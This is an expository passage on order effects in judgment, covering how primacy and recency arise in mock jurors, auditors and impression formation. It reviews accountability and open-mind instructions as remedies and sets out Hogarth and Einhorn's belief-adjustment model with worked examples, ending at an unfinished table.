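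Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020), in *Is justice blind or myopic?*, report a result that counts against the argument. They played recordings of two armed-robbery reports to 71 psychology students acting as mock jurors. In each report, one voice gave 27 true statements and another gave seven false ones, and the students knew beforehand which voice to disbelieve. The false statements made one robbery look worse than it was and the other look less serious. Some students learned before listening that they would have to justify their judgments on video, some learned this after listening but before judging, and some did not expect to be questioned.

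After judging both defendants, the students took a memory test in which they marked statements as true, false or new. Pantazi and colleagues scored how well they could tell true statements from false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The unaccountable students scored 0.91, those who learned late that they were accountable scored 0.88, and those who learned early scored 0.79. Only the difference between the early group and the unaccountable group was statistically significant. The groups were about equally ready to answer "true", so the early group had not just become more suspicious of everything.

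The late group scored much like the group that was not held accountable, as we would expect if an announcement can only affect the reading that follows it. But in this experiment the early announcement seems to have made reading worse. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that the pressure used up mental resources, or that trying harder to sort true from false made the false statements more memorable.

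Accountable participants in the 1989 experiment were more nervous than the others, rating their nervousness at 4.30 out of 7 compared with 3.11, although they also said they were having more fun. Nervousness does not necessarily damage encoding, though. Bagley (2007) found that auditors who had to answer to several parties worried more about evaluation, but found no effect of this worry on how they encoded or performed a complex task.

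The mock jurors also judged a defendant more severely when the false statements counted against him, by 0.94 points on scales from 0 to 10. Accountability made no reliable difference, whether it came early or late. The study had enough participants to detect an effect as large as Tetlock's but could easily have missed a smaller one.

This result is better read as a limit of the remedy than as a failure to replicate it. Pantazi and colleagues mixed the false statements in with the true ones and did not test whether the order of the evidence mattered. Closer reading can help people who neglect good evidence, but these mock jurors had to disregard some of the evidence, and closer reading may only have fixed it more firmly in their minds. The task is therefore more like belief perseverance than primacy, although the jurors knew the statements were false when they heard them.

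Professional experience did not prevent the problem either. Pantazi and colleagues gave the same reports to 42 working judges, without any accountability instruction. The judges proposed sentences averaging 2.3 years when the false evidence was aggravating and 1.18 years when it was mitigating. That gap may be exaggerated, because the averages exclude 13 outlying sentences, all for the defendant with the mitigating evidence. But the judges also remembered false statements as true much more often than true ones as false. Being used to having their decisions reviewed on appeal apparently did not protect them.

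### Correcting a judgment afterwards

For primacy, the claim that self-criticism can come too late depends only on the murder trial experiment, which had 72 participants according to Schillemans. With three announcement conditions and two orders of evidence, equal groups would have had at most 12 people each. If guilt ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two order effects would have a standard error of about 1.15 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect of timing.

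When planning their own study, Pantazi and colleagues estimated Tetlock's accountability effect at f = 0.49; values above 0.4 are conventionally considered large. Small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because modest results in small samples rarely reach significance. Anyone repeating the murder-trial experiment should therefore plan for a smaller effect.

People do seem able to correct some order effects themselves after seeing the evidence. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, studied auditors judging whether a company could stay in business (a "going concern"). The auditors gave too much weight to the latest evidence, but a simple technique for reviewing their own judgment eliminated the effect.

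They may not be able to repair primacy in the same way. In recency, the judge neglects the early items but may have read them carefully and only need to recall them. In primacy, the judge reads the neglected items after forming an impression, and if that impression changed how the judge understood them, recalling them will not help much.

### Changed thinking or changed answers

An accountable judge could give safer answers without thinking any differently. Tetlock and Mellers write in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that an audience can affect what intelligence analysts say they think, how they actually think, or both. Whether safer answers would appear to reduce primacy depends on what the judge considers safe.

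Suppose jurors rate guilt from 0 to 10, and the average is 7 when the incriminating evidence comes first and 5 when it comes last, an order effect of 2. If accountability makes everyone more reluctant to convict and lowers every rating by 1, the averages become 6 and 4 and the order effect is still 2. But if it moves every rating halfway toward the middle of the scale, the averages become 6 and 5, and the order effect halves without anyone understanding the evidence better.

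The late announcement helps to rule out safe answers as the whole explanation. People who learn they are accountable just before answering have the same reason to choose a safe number as people who knew all along. If people were only choosing safe numbers, the late announcement in the murder trial experiment should have reduced primacy too, but it did not. This is the best evidence that the early announcement changed more than people's answers. However, the experiment was small, and people who knew early also had longer to prepare a safe answer.

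Lists of people's thoughts offer another way to examine the same question. In the 1989 experiment, people expected their discussion partner to see only their opinion ratings, so they had less reason to try to impress the partner with their lists. They may still have used the lists to rehearse for the discussion.

The thought lists suggest that accountability changed both what people thought and how they answered. When people listed their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal partner averaged 5.49 on the opinion scale and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.37, compared with 4.80 for people who were not accountable. When people gave their opinions first, the audience made no significant difference. If they had only been adjusting their answers to please their partner, they could have done so just as easily without listing thoughts first. The shift shrank but did not disappear when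 Tetlock and colleagues controlled for the content of the thoughts, so some of it seems not to have depended on the thoughts people wrote down.

In a trial experiment, thoughts that jurors write down after the verdict may be reasons they invented to justify it. Collecting thoughts while jurors read avoids this, but it interrupts them and may change their judgment. A better test of encoding would ask jurors afterwards what each piece of evidence suggested about the defendant. If first impressions bias encoding, jurors who read the evidence in opposite orders should interpret the same item differently, even when they remember it perfectly. Announcing accountability early, but not late, should bring those interpretations closer together.

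### Conditions for accountability to help

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that only some kinds of accountability lead to effortful, self-critical thinking. They expected it mainly when people learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and when the audience:

- has views that they do not know;
- wants an accurate judgment;
- cares more about how they reach the judgment than about which one they reach;
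- is reasonably well informed; and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Even then, more thinking reduces a bias only if the bias comes from too little thinking. The audience can also matter in ways that a general instruction to "justify your answer" hides. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of how managers in advertising combined their private judgment with market research, reports that accountability affected the balance between the two differently in different departments.

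The condition about how people reach a judgment refers to the difference between process and outcome accountability. Process accountability requires people to show that they reasoned well, whatever happens later, while outcome accountability requires them to be right, however they got there. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared the two in experiments on probability judgments and found benefits only from process accountability. Tetlock and Mellers cite this study as evidence that accountability can improve calibration. People are well calibrated if, for example, the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

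The difference may arise partly because telling people to be right doesn't tell them how to use the evidence. A juror who must describe how each item affected the verdict has a reason to notice an item that had no effect, while one who only needs the right verdict may feel that the first strong item has settled it. People held accountable for outcomes can also be punished for bad luck. According to Tetlock and Mellers, this can push forecasters toward the consensus or, if they have already committed themselves, toward defending a failing prediction.

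People can also manipulate the outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if their division earned more than in the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing shipment dates and paying for services before receiving them, which cost the company money.

Process accountability has its own weakness, since people can learn to look rigorous. They may put their effort into impressing a supervisor and have less left for understanding the problem. A juror could write a careful paragraph about every exhibit and still let the first one decide the case. Tetlock and Mellers therefore favour considering mixtures of process and outcome accountability, weighted to suit the task. A fictional trial has no true verdict to check, so participants can only be held accountable for their reasons.

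### Recency in audits

Auditors read evidence in sequence and expect a superior to review their work, which makes them useful subjects for testing whether accountability also reduces recency. Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, proposed a way to predict which biases accountability should reduce. Some biases are strategic. They arise when people weigh the effort of thinking harder against the benefits of being accurate, fast and able to justify a decision, and decide the effort is not worth it. Accountability makes the effort more worthwhile, so it should reduce these biases.

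Other biases are data-related, meaning they come from how people use the information in their memories or in front of them. Trying harder does not give people better information, so Kennedy expected accountability not to reduce these biases. Her example was the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of ignoring knowledge that one should set aside. For instance, an auditor who knows that a company later failed may overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand.

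Kennedy classed recency as strategic and tested both it and the curse of knowledge on MBA students and professional auditors. Accountability eliminated recency among the students, but the auditors showed none to begin with. Accountability did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either group. These results fit her predictions, but only the student results are direct evidence that accountability reduces recency.

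The abstract of her dissertation does not specify when the students learned that they were accountable. Her result therefore extends accountability as a remedy to recency effects, but does not show that its timing matters there too. Timing could easily matter less for recency because the neglected items may still be intact in memory, which is also why self-review is promising.

Kennedy's distinction can also be used to restate the encoding argument about primacy. While a juror is still reading, neglect of the later evidence is a strategic bias, because more effort would correct it. After the reading, the juror has only an incomplete or slanted memory to work from, and more effort cannot improve it. On this view, accountability can reduce primacy only if it is announced before the juror finishes reading. Kennedy did not test this, and it assumes that jurors cannot go back to the evidence.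 If they can, a late announcement might still work.

She suspected that auditors showed no recency because they carry the habits of an accountable job into the laboratory. Other studies make this doubtful as a general explanation. Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, gave auditors two favourable and two unfavourable pieces of evidence about a company's internal controls, in opposite orders, and asked them to revise their opinion after each piece. The auditors showed recency, and experience did not seem to reduce it. The experiment *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) did find that audit experience reduced recency. Ashton and Kennedy later found recency among staff auditors, who work in an accountable profession.

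Auditors also respond to being made accountable in an experiment, so accountability at work has probably not already had its full effect on them. In a study by Johnson, professional auditors assessed the risk that each of 20 inventory items would become obsolete. Some expected a reviewer to ask for explanations, and others answered anonymously. The accountable auditors agreed more with one another and had better insight into their own judgments. The results suggest that professionals who work under regular review still judge differently when nobody will check, but the study did not vary the order of the evidence.

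The bankruptcy experiment could have provided a test with professionals who did show recency, but its results are inconclusive. Schillemans announced accountability beforehand to some of the people in his first two samples, but many apparently missed it. He then used a stronger announcement with the judges and legal professionals. In the abstract he lists an absence of recency bias among the benefits of accountability, but in the results section he compares the orders of evidence only for the first two samples. For the judges and legal professionals he reports better recall and fewer mistakes, which may well accompany a smaller order effect but do not demonstrate one.

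Research on accountability in auditing appears to have slowed. Hoang, Luo and Salterio (2018), in *Appendix to Group audits*, searched for studies to advise the bodies that set auditing standards. They kept 19 articles published through 2003 and only four published later, although their search addressed a narrow question about who takes responsibility for an audit.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether the timing of accountability changes an order effect, and there appears to be no field experiment on accountability and the order in which people read evidence. Recent work has tested accountability against other biases in real workplaces. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026), whose analyses were registered in advance, describes itself as the first field experiment on whether accountability reduces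 discrimination at work.

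## Instructions to withhold judgment

People who expect to justify a verdict have a reason to delay deciding. A more direct approach is to tell them to wait, as trial judges routinely tell jurors. In 1957 the psychologist Abraham Luchins tested warnings of this kind and found that they could reduce a primacy effect or turn it into a recency effect. The likely effect of such an instruction depends on what "withholding judgment" means, because people can do it in one sense but not in another.

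### Keeping quiet, staying undecided and reading evenly

Telling jurors to withhold judgment can mean telling them to keep quiet about the verdict, to stay undecided even in private, or to weigh each new item of evidence without letting their current leaning change what it seems to show. Court instructions often don't distinguish between these. California's Penal Code requires judges to tell jurors not to "form or express any opinion" on the case until it is theirs to decide. That covers the first two meanings, but doesn't help a juror who has begun to lean weigh the next witness's testimony evenly.

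In *Suspended Judgment* (2013), the philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgment takes more than having no belief. Someone who has never heard of a defendant believes neither that he is guilty nor that he is innocent, but has not suspended judgment about him. On her account, suspended judgment is a distinct attitude toward a question, such as whether the defendant did it. In *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), she ties this attitude closely to inquiry, so that a person who suspends judgment on a question is still asking it. Matthew McGrath's *Being Neutral* (2021) separates neutrality from putting off a judgment until one is better placed to make it. An agnostic who has given up on the question of God's existence is neutral but is not putting off a judgment, as a juror should.

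Friedman also holds that people can suspend judgment on a question while thinking one answer more probable than the other. This matters because jurors would have to ignore evidence to avoid leaning either way. In the earlier example of the gardener and the cook, a judge who has seen only the muddy boot should think the gardener four times as likely as the cook to be the culprit, but should not treat the question as answered.

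The judge must also read the clues evenly, so that a leaning after the first clue doesn't change how strongly the second one counts. Suppose the judge instead halves the strength of any clue that points away from the current favourite. If the boot comes first, the odds rise to 4:1 for the gardener. The missing key should halve them, but the judge treats it as uninformative, so the odds stay at 4:1, or 80%. If the key comes first, the cook leads by 2:1, the judge counts the boot at half its strength, and the odds end up even, or 50%. The correct probability for the gardener is 67% in either order.

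Earlier evidence can still properly affect how people interpret later evidence. If a witness has lied about where she was standing, a juror may reasonably doubt what she says next about the time. That doubt is based on the lie itself, which would be just as relevant to someone who had no idea who was guilty.

A juror may say nothing throughout a trial but think, by the end of the prosecution's case, that the defendant is probably guilty. She is undecided if she is still asking whether he did it, but not if she has privately settled the question and is only waiting for the trial to end. Whether she weighs the evidence evenly depends on how she treats the alibi witness. She might have decided already, yet give the alibi its full weight and change her mind. Or she might sincerely regard the question as open while finding small faults in everything the defence presents. Because she stays silent,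 an observer could not tell these cases apart.

A juror's verdict would depend on the order of the evidence only if she read the evidence unevenly or paid too little attention. Staying undecided helps to the extent that it prevents these problems. Keeping quiet about her view may not help, except that it leaves her with no public position to defend.

### Luchins's warnings

Luchins wrote two short paragraphs about a boy called Jim. In one, Jim walks to a shop with friends, chats to people he knows and greets a girl he has recently met. In the other, he walks home alone, keeps to the shady side of the street and avoids the same girl. Luchins joined the paragraphs into one description and varied which came first. When the sociable paragraph came first, 78% of readers thought Jim was friendly, compared with 18% when it came second. Among people who read only one of the paragraphs, the figures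 were 95% and 3%. Reversing the order made nearly two-thirds as much difference as changing which paragraph people read. This order effect was far larger than the one Sullivan found with lists of adjectives.

In a companion chapter, *Experimental Attempts to Minimize the Impact of First Impressions* (1957), Luchins tried to reduce this effect. He warned some readers about the dangers of first impressions before they read anything, and others between the two paragraphs. Another group did an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, between the paragraphs and received no warning. The table gives the results as later writers usually summarise them.

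| What readers experienced | Order effect |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs without a break or a warning | Primacy |
| A warning before the first paragraph | Weaker primacy |
| A warning between the paragraphs | Recency |
| An unrelated task between the paragraphs | Recency |

The interruptions therefore overcorrected, leading judges to give too much weight to the second paragraph instead of the first. If the aim is to make order irrelevant, this is an improvement only if the new error is smaller, which the direction of the error alone cannot show.

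These results and those of the murder-trial experiment both fit the idea that a remedy has to come before people have seen all the evidence. Luchins's later warning had the greater effect, whereas accountability in Tetlock's experiment helped only if people learned of it early. But Luchins gave his later warning halfway through the evidence, when readers still had a whole paragraph to read and could read it differently. Tetlock's late announcement came after all the evidence, and neither researcher tested the other's late timing.

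Judges who learn halfway through that they will be held accountable might overcorrect and favour the second half. Luchins's readers apparently did so when warned about first impressions between the two paragraphs, although a warning and a demand for reasons may work differently. Because these readers had just finished the first paragraph, they may have taken the warning as a hint to disregard that paragraph rather than as advice to weigh both equally. Readers who got the same warning before the first paragraph had read nothing they could disregard, which may be why they did not overcorrect.

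The arithmetic task contained no hint but still produced recency, which complicates this explanation. Perhaps any interruption weakens people's memory of the first paragraph or separates it from the second. The midpoint warning was itself an interruption, so its wording may have contributed little. To test this, an experimenter would have to compare the warning with a neutral message of the same length at the same point.

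An interruption can also change what people think they are judging. *Self-Schemata and the Primacy Effect* (Nykon, 1983) describes a follow-up that Luchins published in 1958, in which some participants answered a questionnaire between the two descriptions of Jim. They showed recency, but many of them said that the descriptions could not refer to the same person, and some concluded that there were "two distinct Jims". Participants who read straight through had little difficulty seeing him as one person. Leach found the same pattern in 1974. Nykon points out that people who no longer see Jim as one person may show recency for that reason alone. If so, they may simply have rated the second Jim, and the interruption did not make them fairer readers.

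That explanation would not easily apply to a trial, where everyone knows there is one defendant. But it does give a reason not to trust a final rating alone as evidence that a remedy works. An experimenter also needs to know what people thought they were rating and whether they used all the evidence.

Not everyone has a primacy effect to correct, either. Nykon asked female undergraduates to describe themselves, then played them recorded descriptions of people. The information that came first had more influence among 59 students who did not describe themselves as strongly or consistently introverted or extraverted, but he found no effect of order among 73 who did. A general warning about first impressions might help the first group but make the second undervalue the early information for no good reason.

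Lawyers took an interest in warnings because the prosecution in American criminal trials usually speaks both first and last. Lawson's *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion* (1968) reviewed the experiments and noted that primacy occurs only under certain conditions. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, Lawson still thought that primacy influenced jurors, and he cited a study in which a warning about first impressions had some success in reducing it. Temple Law School also describes a 2020 mock trial by Engel, Timme and Glöckner, in which an employee was accused of stealing from the company safe. When all the incriminating evidence came first, 32% of participants convicted, compared with 40% when the evidence came in a balanced order. This suggests a recency effect, so a warning about first impressions might have been unnecessary or even harmful in that case.

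The same experiment shows that a leaning need not determine the verdict. Some participants reported halfway through which way they leaned, and those who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned strongly towards guilt. Stating this leaning did not strengthen primacy, although the researchers had expected it to, and the evidence these participants saw last still influenced them. In this case, they did not need an instruction to have no leaning in order to respond to later evidence.

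### What happens when jurors may talk

Jurors usually hear the open-mind instruction at the start of a trial and again at breaks. If the timing results for accountability also apply to this instruction, that is early enough to reduce primacy effects. Kassin and Wrightsman (1979), in *On the Requirements of Proof*, found that timing mattered for a different instruction, on the presumption of innocence and the burden of proof. Mock jurors who heard it before the evidence were less likely to convict than those who heard it afterwards, who voted much like those who never heard it. But this instruction concerned how much proof a conviction needs, and the experimenters were not measuring an order effect.

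The open-mind instruction is difficult to study in real trials because courts give it to nearly all jurors. Courts traditionally pair it with a ban on discussing the case before deliberations begin. Arizona separated the two in 1995, when it began allowing jurors in civil trials to discuss the evidence during the trial. They may do so only in the jury room with every juror present, and they must still reserve judgment about the outcome.

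Critics feared that early discussion would lead to early verdicts. Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman (2000), in *Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial*, tested the reform in a field experiment that randomly assigned real civil trials to allow or prohibit discussion. Judges agreed with the juries' verdicts about equally often under both rules. This is some reassurance that discussion did not make verdicts worse, but agreement with the judge is a crude test because the judge hears the evidence in the same order as the jury. If both give too much weight to the plaintiff's opening case, they can agree on the wrong verdict.

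For *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues (2003) filmed the jury rooms in 50 Arizona trials with the court's permission. Jurors used the discussions mainly to check what witnesses had said and to clear up confusion, and the researchers found little sign that talking committed juries to premature verdicts. Jurors did break some rules, such as by often discussing the case when some of the group were absent. Observers could see such violations on film, but they could not see whether a juror had silently reached a decision.

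These studies test whether jurors can discuss evidence without deciding the case too soon. They do not test whether telling jurors to keep an open mind makes a difference, because jurors under both rules received some version of that instruction. The studies also could not reverse the order in which the two sides presented their evidence, and a juror's first impression could have affected everything that followed under either rule.

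Asking jurors after a trial is not a good way to learn whether they withheld judgment. Mitchell (2000), in *Why Should The Prosecutor Get The Last Word?*, discusses research by the sociologist Bettyruth Walter, who watched closing arguments in 66 trials and interviewed 223 jurors. Although 88% of them called closing arguments important, jurors mostly said that the speeches had not changed their opinions. Taken literally, their answers mean that many had formed opinions before the trial was over, despite the usual instruction. Mitchell warns against this reading because the judge had just told the jurors that lawyers' arguments are not evidence, and because jurors like to see themselves as in charge of the decision. He also thinks that deliberation produces a shared account of the verdict, which replaces each juror's memory of their own reasoning.

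The same pressures would affect a juror asked "Did you keep an open mind?" The respectable answer is yes, and a juror who eventually voted with the others has little reason to recall being certain of the opposite verdict on the first day.

### People decide sooner than they expect

Jurors who promise to wait may also mean it and still decide sooner than they expect. Klein and O'Brien (2018), in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, compared how much information people expected to need for a decision with how much they used. In one of their seven studies, 207 people saw a collage of 40 similar paintings and looked closely at one of them. Some then predicted how many they would need to view before knowing whether they liked the style, and their average prediction was about 16. The others viewed the paintings one at a time until they had made up their minds, and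 needed between three and four on average. They had no reason to hurry, since they knew they would have to look at all 40 anyway.

Another study looked at judgments about people, which are closer to a juror's task. Researchers asked how many bad grades in a row would show that someone was a bad student, with similar questions about a neighbour's character, an athlete's ability, a person's happiness and a gambler's luck. People predicted that they would need 5.25 bad outcomes on average, but those who saw the outcomes one by one needed only 3.46. For good outcomes the figures were 5.50 and 3.35, so people also reached favourable judgments sooner than predicted. In a further study, 124 MBA students wrote as many short essays about their experience as they thought a hiring manager would need to form a general view of them. They wrote 3.81 on average, but the managers needed only 2.09.

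Most of these comparisons are between one group's predictions and another group's behaviour. One study compared people's predictions with their own behaviour during a five-day trial of an email service that sent them cat videos and jokes. After the first day, 22% had made up their minds. The rest predicted on average that they would do so after 3.41 days, but took 2.98. This is better evidence that individuals misjudge how soon they will decide, though the difference was less than half a day.

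Deciding early was often reasonable in these studies. The paintings were deliberately alike, and the student's grades were either all low or all high, so later items added little information. In another study, people guessed the winners of elections from the candidates' photographs, and they were no more accurate after looking for five seconds than after one. At a trial, by contrast, evidence conflicts, and the defence may completely change how the case looks. Klein and O'Brien expect people to gather more evidence when the stakes are very high, as in sentencing, but they did not vary the stakes or test whether people would predict their own behaviour more accurately when the stakes are high.

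These studies show that people tend to feel convinced earlier than they expect to. A juror who plans to start weighing the case "once I've heard enough" may reach that point during the first witness's testimony. However, the researchers did not tell participants to withhold judgment, so the studies do not show that people would disobey such an instruction. They also did not present contrary evidence to people who had made up their minds, who might still have weighed it impartially. Asch compared forming an impression to hearing a melody, but wrote in the same passage that later observation "may enrich or upset our first view". Even on his account, then, people who cannot stay undecided about someone may still be able to change their minds.

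Delaying a decision may reduce primacy effects even when intending to keep an open mind does not. Duke Today's *Yet Another Reason Why You Should Sleep on it* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants looked through boxes of goods at an imaginary garage sale and chose the boxes they thought most valuable. People who chose straight away favoured boxes with the valuable items at the beginning. Those who chose the next day favoured boxes equally whether the valuable items came at the beginning, middle or end. The delay seems to have reduced primacy without any instruction to keep an open mind.

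In the garage-sale experiment, the people who chose immediately favoured the early items. This is hard to reconcile with the view that first impressions bias judgment during reading, because the delay came afterwards. It also fits poorly with Schillemans's suggestion that a two-minute pause might explain why Tetlock's participants showed primacy and his own did not. However, the difference between the tasks may matter, since a first impression of a defendant can change how people interpret the next witness's testimony, whereas a valuable lamp stays valuable whatever else is in the box. A night's sleep might correct a hasty addition of values more easily than a slanted interpretation.

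### Does understanding require belief?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert makes a more radical claim in *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991). He argues that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it, and can reject it only afterwards, with some effort. He traces this view to Spinoza, and attributes to Descartes the alternative view that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it. If Gilbert is right, nobody can suspend belief in testimony while taking it in.

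Gilbert's evidence comes from interrupting people before they have time to reject what they have read. In 1990 experiments with Krull and Malone, people read definitions of invented foreign words and learned a moment later whether each was true or false. On some trials a distracting task followed, which made people more likely to remember false definitions as true, but not true ones as false. In a 1993 study with Tafarodi and Malone, people read crime reports that included statements they knew to be false. Distracted readers recommended much longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crime look worse. Pantazi and colleagues adapted this design using robbery reports, and their mock jurors made the same kind of error without any distraction.

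Later experiments suggest that the claim is too strong. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, noted that many of the statements used in such experiments were uninformative when false. People learn almost nothing from being told that a made-up word does not mean "star", but they do learn something about a person from being told that he or she does not own a television. When knowing that a statement was false was informative in this way, interruption did not make people forget that it was false. In a second experiment, words that followed from a statement came to mind faster when people knew the statement was true than when they did not know whether it was true or false. This would be surprising if people automatically believed whatever they understood.

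In *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that people who already knew something about the subject rejected false statements quickly, even while doing another task. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, found that people were less likely to call statements true if they could say they were unsure. People may therefore sometimes appear to believe a statement because they had to choose between "true" and "false" before they had made up their minds.

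A juror usually has little prior knowledge of the events and hears many statements that would be informative if false, so these replies have opposite implications for a trial. Even if Gilbert were entirely right, his claim is about individual statements, not verdicts. A juror who automatically believes that a neighbour saw the defendant leave the building can still be undecided about murder. And if people accept everything at first, that alone would not produce primacy, because they would accept the defence's statements as readily as the prosecution's. Something else would have to give the early statements an advantage, such as their effect on how the juror interprets the later ones.

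If doubt takes effort, people who are tired, distracted or short of time would doubt less, and telling them to keep an open mind would not restore their ability to doubt. Kruglanski and Freund's finding about time pressure is consistent with this, although they explained it differently.

### An instruction that people can follow and check

A useful instruction would tell people what to do when they notice themselves leaning toward one side. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared two ways of asking people to be fair. Their participants had strong opinions on capital punishment and read two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether it deters murder. The researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as a judge or juror, but these participants still rated the study that supported their side as the better one, much like people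 who had received no such advice. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction, and this largely removed the bias.

These participants already held their opinions rather than forming them from the first half of the evidence, so the experiment does not measure primacy. But they made the error that reading evidence evenhandedly should prevent. "Be unbiased" doesn't tell people how to be unbiased, and those who think they already are will see nothing to change. The question about opposite results gives them a specific task. A juror could do something equivalent by asking how likely each new piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if he were innocent.

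The instruction should also specify when it ends. "Until both sides have closed" is better than "until you have heard enough", because jurors tend to feel early on that they have heard enough. The instruction should come before any evidence, since people who receive it midway may take it as criticism of what they have just read. A judge who repeats it at a break could add that the earlier evidence still counts in full.

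Withholding judgment can mean keeping quiet, staying undecided or reading the evidence evenly, and compliance has to be checked differently for each. An observer can check that jurors keep quiet. Staying undecided is private, and asking jurors whether they have decided may prompt them to decide, though an "undecided" option would at least avoid forcing a choice. An experimenter can test for even reading by giving people the evidence in opposite orders and asking what a self-contained item suggests about the defendant, since people who read evenly should agree regardless of order.

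The final verdicts also need checking, because a warning to withhold judgment can reduce primacy so much that it produces recency. The warning would succeed only if it brought the order effect close to zero.

Forensic laboratories have found a way to rely less on examiners' self-control. Temple Law School reports that fingerprint examiners now learn to record the important features of a print from a crime scene before they look at the suspect's print. An examiner who saw the suspect's print first might look for matching features and overlook the differences. The written record also lets someone else see what the examiner noticed before seeing the suspect's print. A juror cannot study the defence's evidence before hearing the prosecution's, but could write down how strong each item seems as it arrives. That record would make uneven interpretation of the evidence easier to detect, but responding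 after every item can itself change how much weight people give to the beginning and the end.

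## Step-by-step and end-of-sequence judgments

A juror who writes down how strong each piece of evidence seems is close to giving a step-by-step response. In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), the decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to explain why some experiments had found primacy and others recency. Their belief-adjustment model predicts the direction of the effect from how often people respond, how complex the task is and how many pieces of evidence there are.

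### How the model adjusts a belief

The model describes a judge who holds a current opinion, called the anchor, and moves it up or down as each item arrives. After item number k, the strength of the belief is

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k[s(x_k) − R].

Here S_(k−1) is the belief before the item, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(x_k) is the judge's own evaluation of the item. R is the reference point for that evaluation, and the weight w_k determines how far the belief moves.

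The value of R depends on the question. In what Hogarth and Einhorn call evaluation mode, judges treat each item as evidence for or against a claim, such as a defendant's guilt. R is then 0, and items range from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). In estimation mode, judges form an average, such as how likeable someone is overall. R is then the current belief, S_(k−1), and items range from 0 to 1. A remark worth 0.6 therefore lowers an average of 0.8 in estimation mode, while in evaluation mode even a slightly incriminating clue makes a suspect look slightly more guilty.

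The weight depends on the current belief and on the direction of the item:

w_k = α × S_(k−1) for negative evidence, where s(x_k) is below R;

w_k = β × (1 − S_(k−1)) for positive evidence, where s(x_k) is above R.

The constants α and β run from 0 to 1 and measure how sensitive the judge is to negative and positive evidence. The stronger a belief is, the more bad news weakens it and the less good news strengthens it, which Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call a contrast or surprise effect.

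A judge in evaluation mode might start at 0.50, with both constants set to 1, and read one item worth +0.4 and another worth −0.4.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Positive first | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
| Negative first | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

In both orders the belief ends up on the side of the later item, which is a recency effect. The first item moves the belief by 0.20 and the second by 0.28. The second has more effect because the first has already pushed the belief the other way, so the belief has further to move. Under Bayes' rule, two equally strong items on opposite sides would cancel out, and the belief would finish at 0.50 in either order.

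The size of this effect does not depend on the starting belief. If the positive item has strength p and the negative item has strength n, ignoring its minus sign, the two final beliefs differ by α × β × p × n, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in the example. Evaluation mode therefore produces recency whenever the judge takes a mixed pair one item at a time, and the effect is larger when the items are stronger.

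When all the evidence points the same way, evaluation mode produces no order effect. Each positive item removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt, so items worth 0.4 and 0.2 leave 48% of the original doubt (0.6 × 0.8) in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) states this prediction for auditors.

In estimation mode, by contrast, order can matter even when both pieces of evidence are favourable. Suppose the judge starts at 0.50 and hears two favourable remarks, worth 0.9 and 0.6. If the better remark comes first, the average rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.63. If it comes last, the average rises to 0.55 and then to 0.71. Anyone using the model to predict an order effect therefore has to know whether people are weighing a claim or averaging a set of qualities.

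### One judgment of the whole series

Asking for a single judgment at the end makes another way of working possible. The judge can combine all the items into one overall evaluation and adjust only once:

S_k = S_0 + w_k[s(x_1, ..., x_k) − R].

In the example above, +0.4 and −0.4 combine to 0, so the belief stays at 0.50 and order has no effect.

Primacy can arise when a judge has no initial opinion and uses the first item as the anchor. Suppose someone hears four remarks about a stranger, two worth 0.8 and two worth 0.2, and wants to average them. Let both sensitivity constants be 0.5. If the good remarks come first, the listener anchors on 0.8, averages the other three to get 0.4, and moves 40% of the way towards that figure, ending at 0.64. If the bad remarks come first, the listener ends at 0.36. In both cases, the first remark gets 60% of the weight and the other three share the remaining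 40%.

A more sensitive listener, with both constants at 1, would show almost no order effect. This listener would move 80% of the way, close to the 75% that is proportionate for three of the four remarks, and would end at 0.48 or 0.52. A single judgment at the end can therefore produce primacy or almost no order effect, depending on the judge's anchor and how far the judge moves from it.

People asked for a single judgment at the end may still update silently after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn thought they would do so when the task is complex. Qiao and Lagnado (2025) explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that combining many items at the end puts a heavy load on memory, so people adjust as they go instead. Hogarth and Einhorn therefore predicted recency in complex tasks even when people answer only once. A task counts as simple if each piece of evidence is a single item of a familiar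 kind, and as complex if it involves a lot of information or unfamiliar material.

Hogarth and Einhorn treated series of up to 12 items as short and series of 17 or more as long. They expected people to become less sensitive to new items over a long series, which can turn recency into primacy. If the judge in the two-item example is only half as sensitive to the second item, the belief ends at 0.56 when the positive item comes first and 0.44 when it comes last.

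For mixed evidence, the predictions are these:

| Length of series | Complexity | Step-by-step response | End-of-sequence response |
|---|---|---|---|
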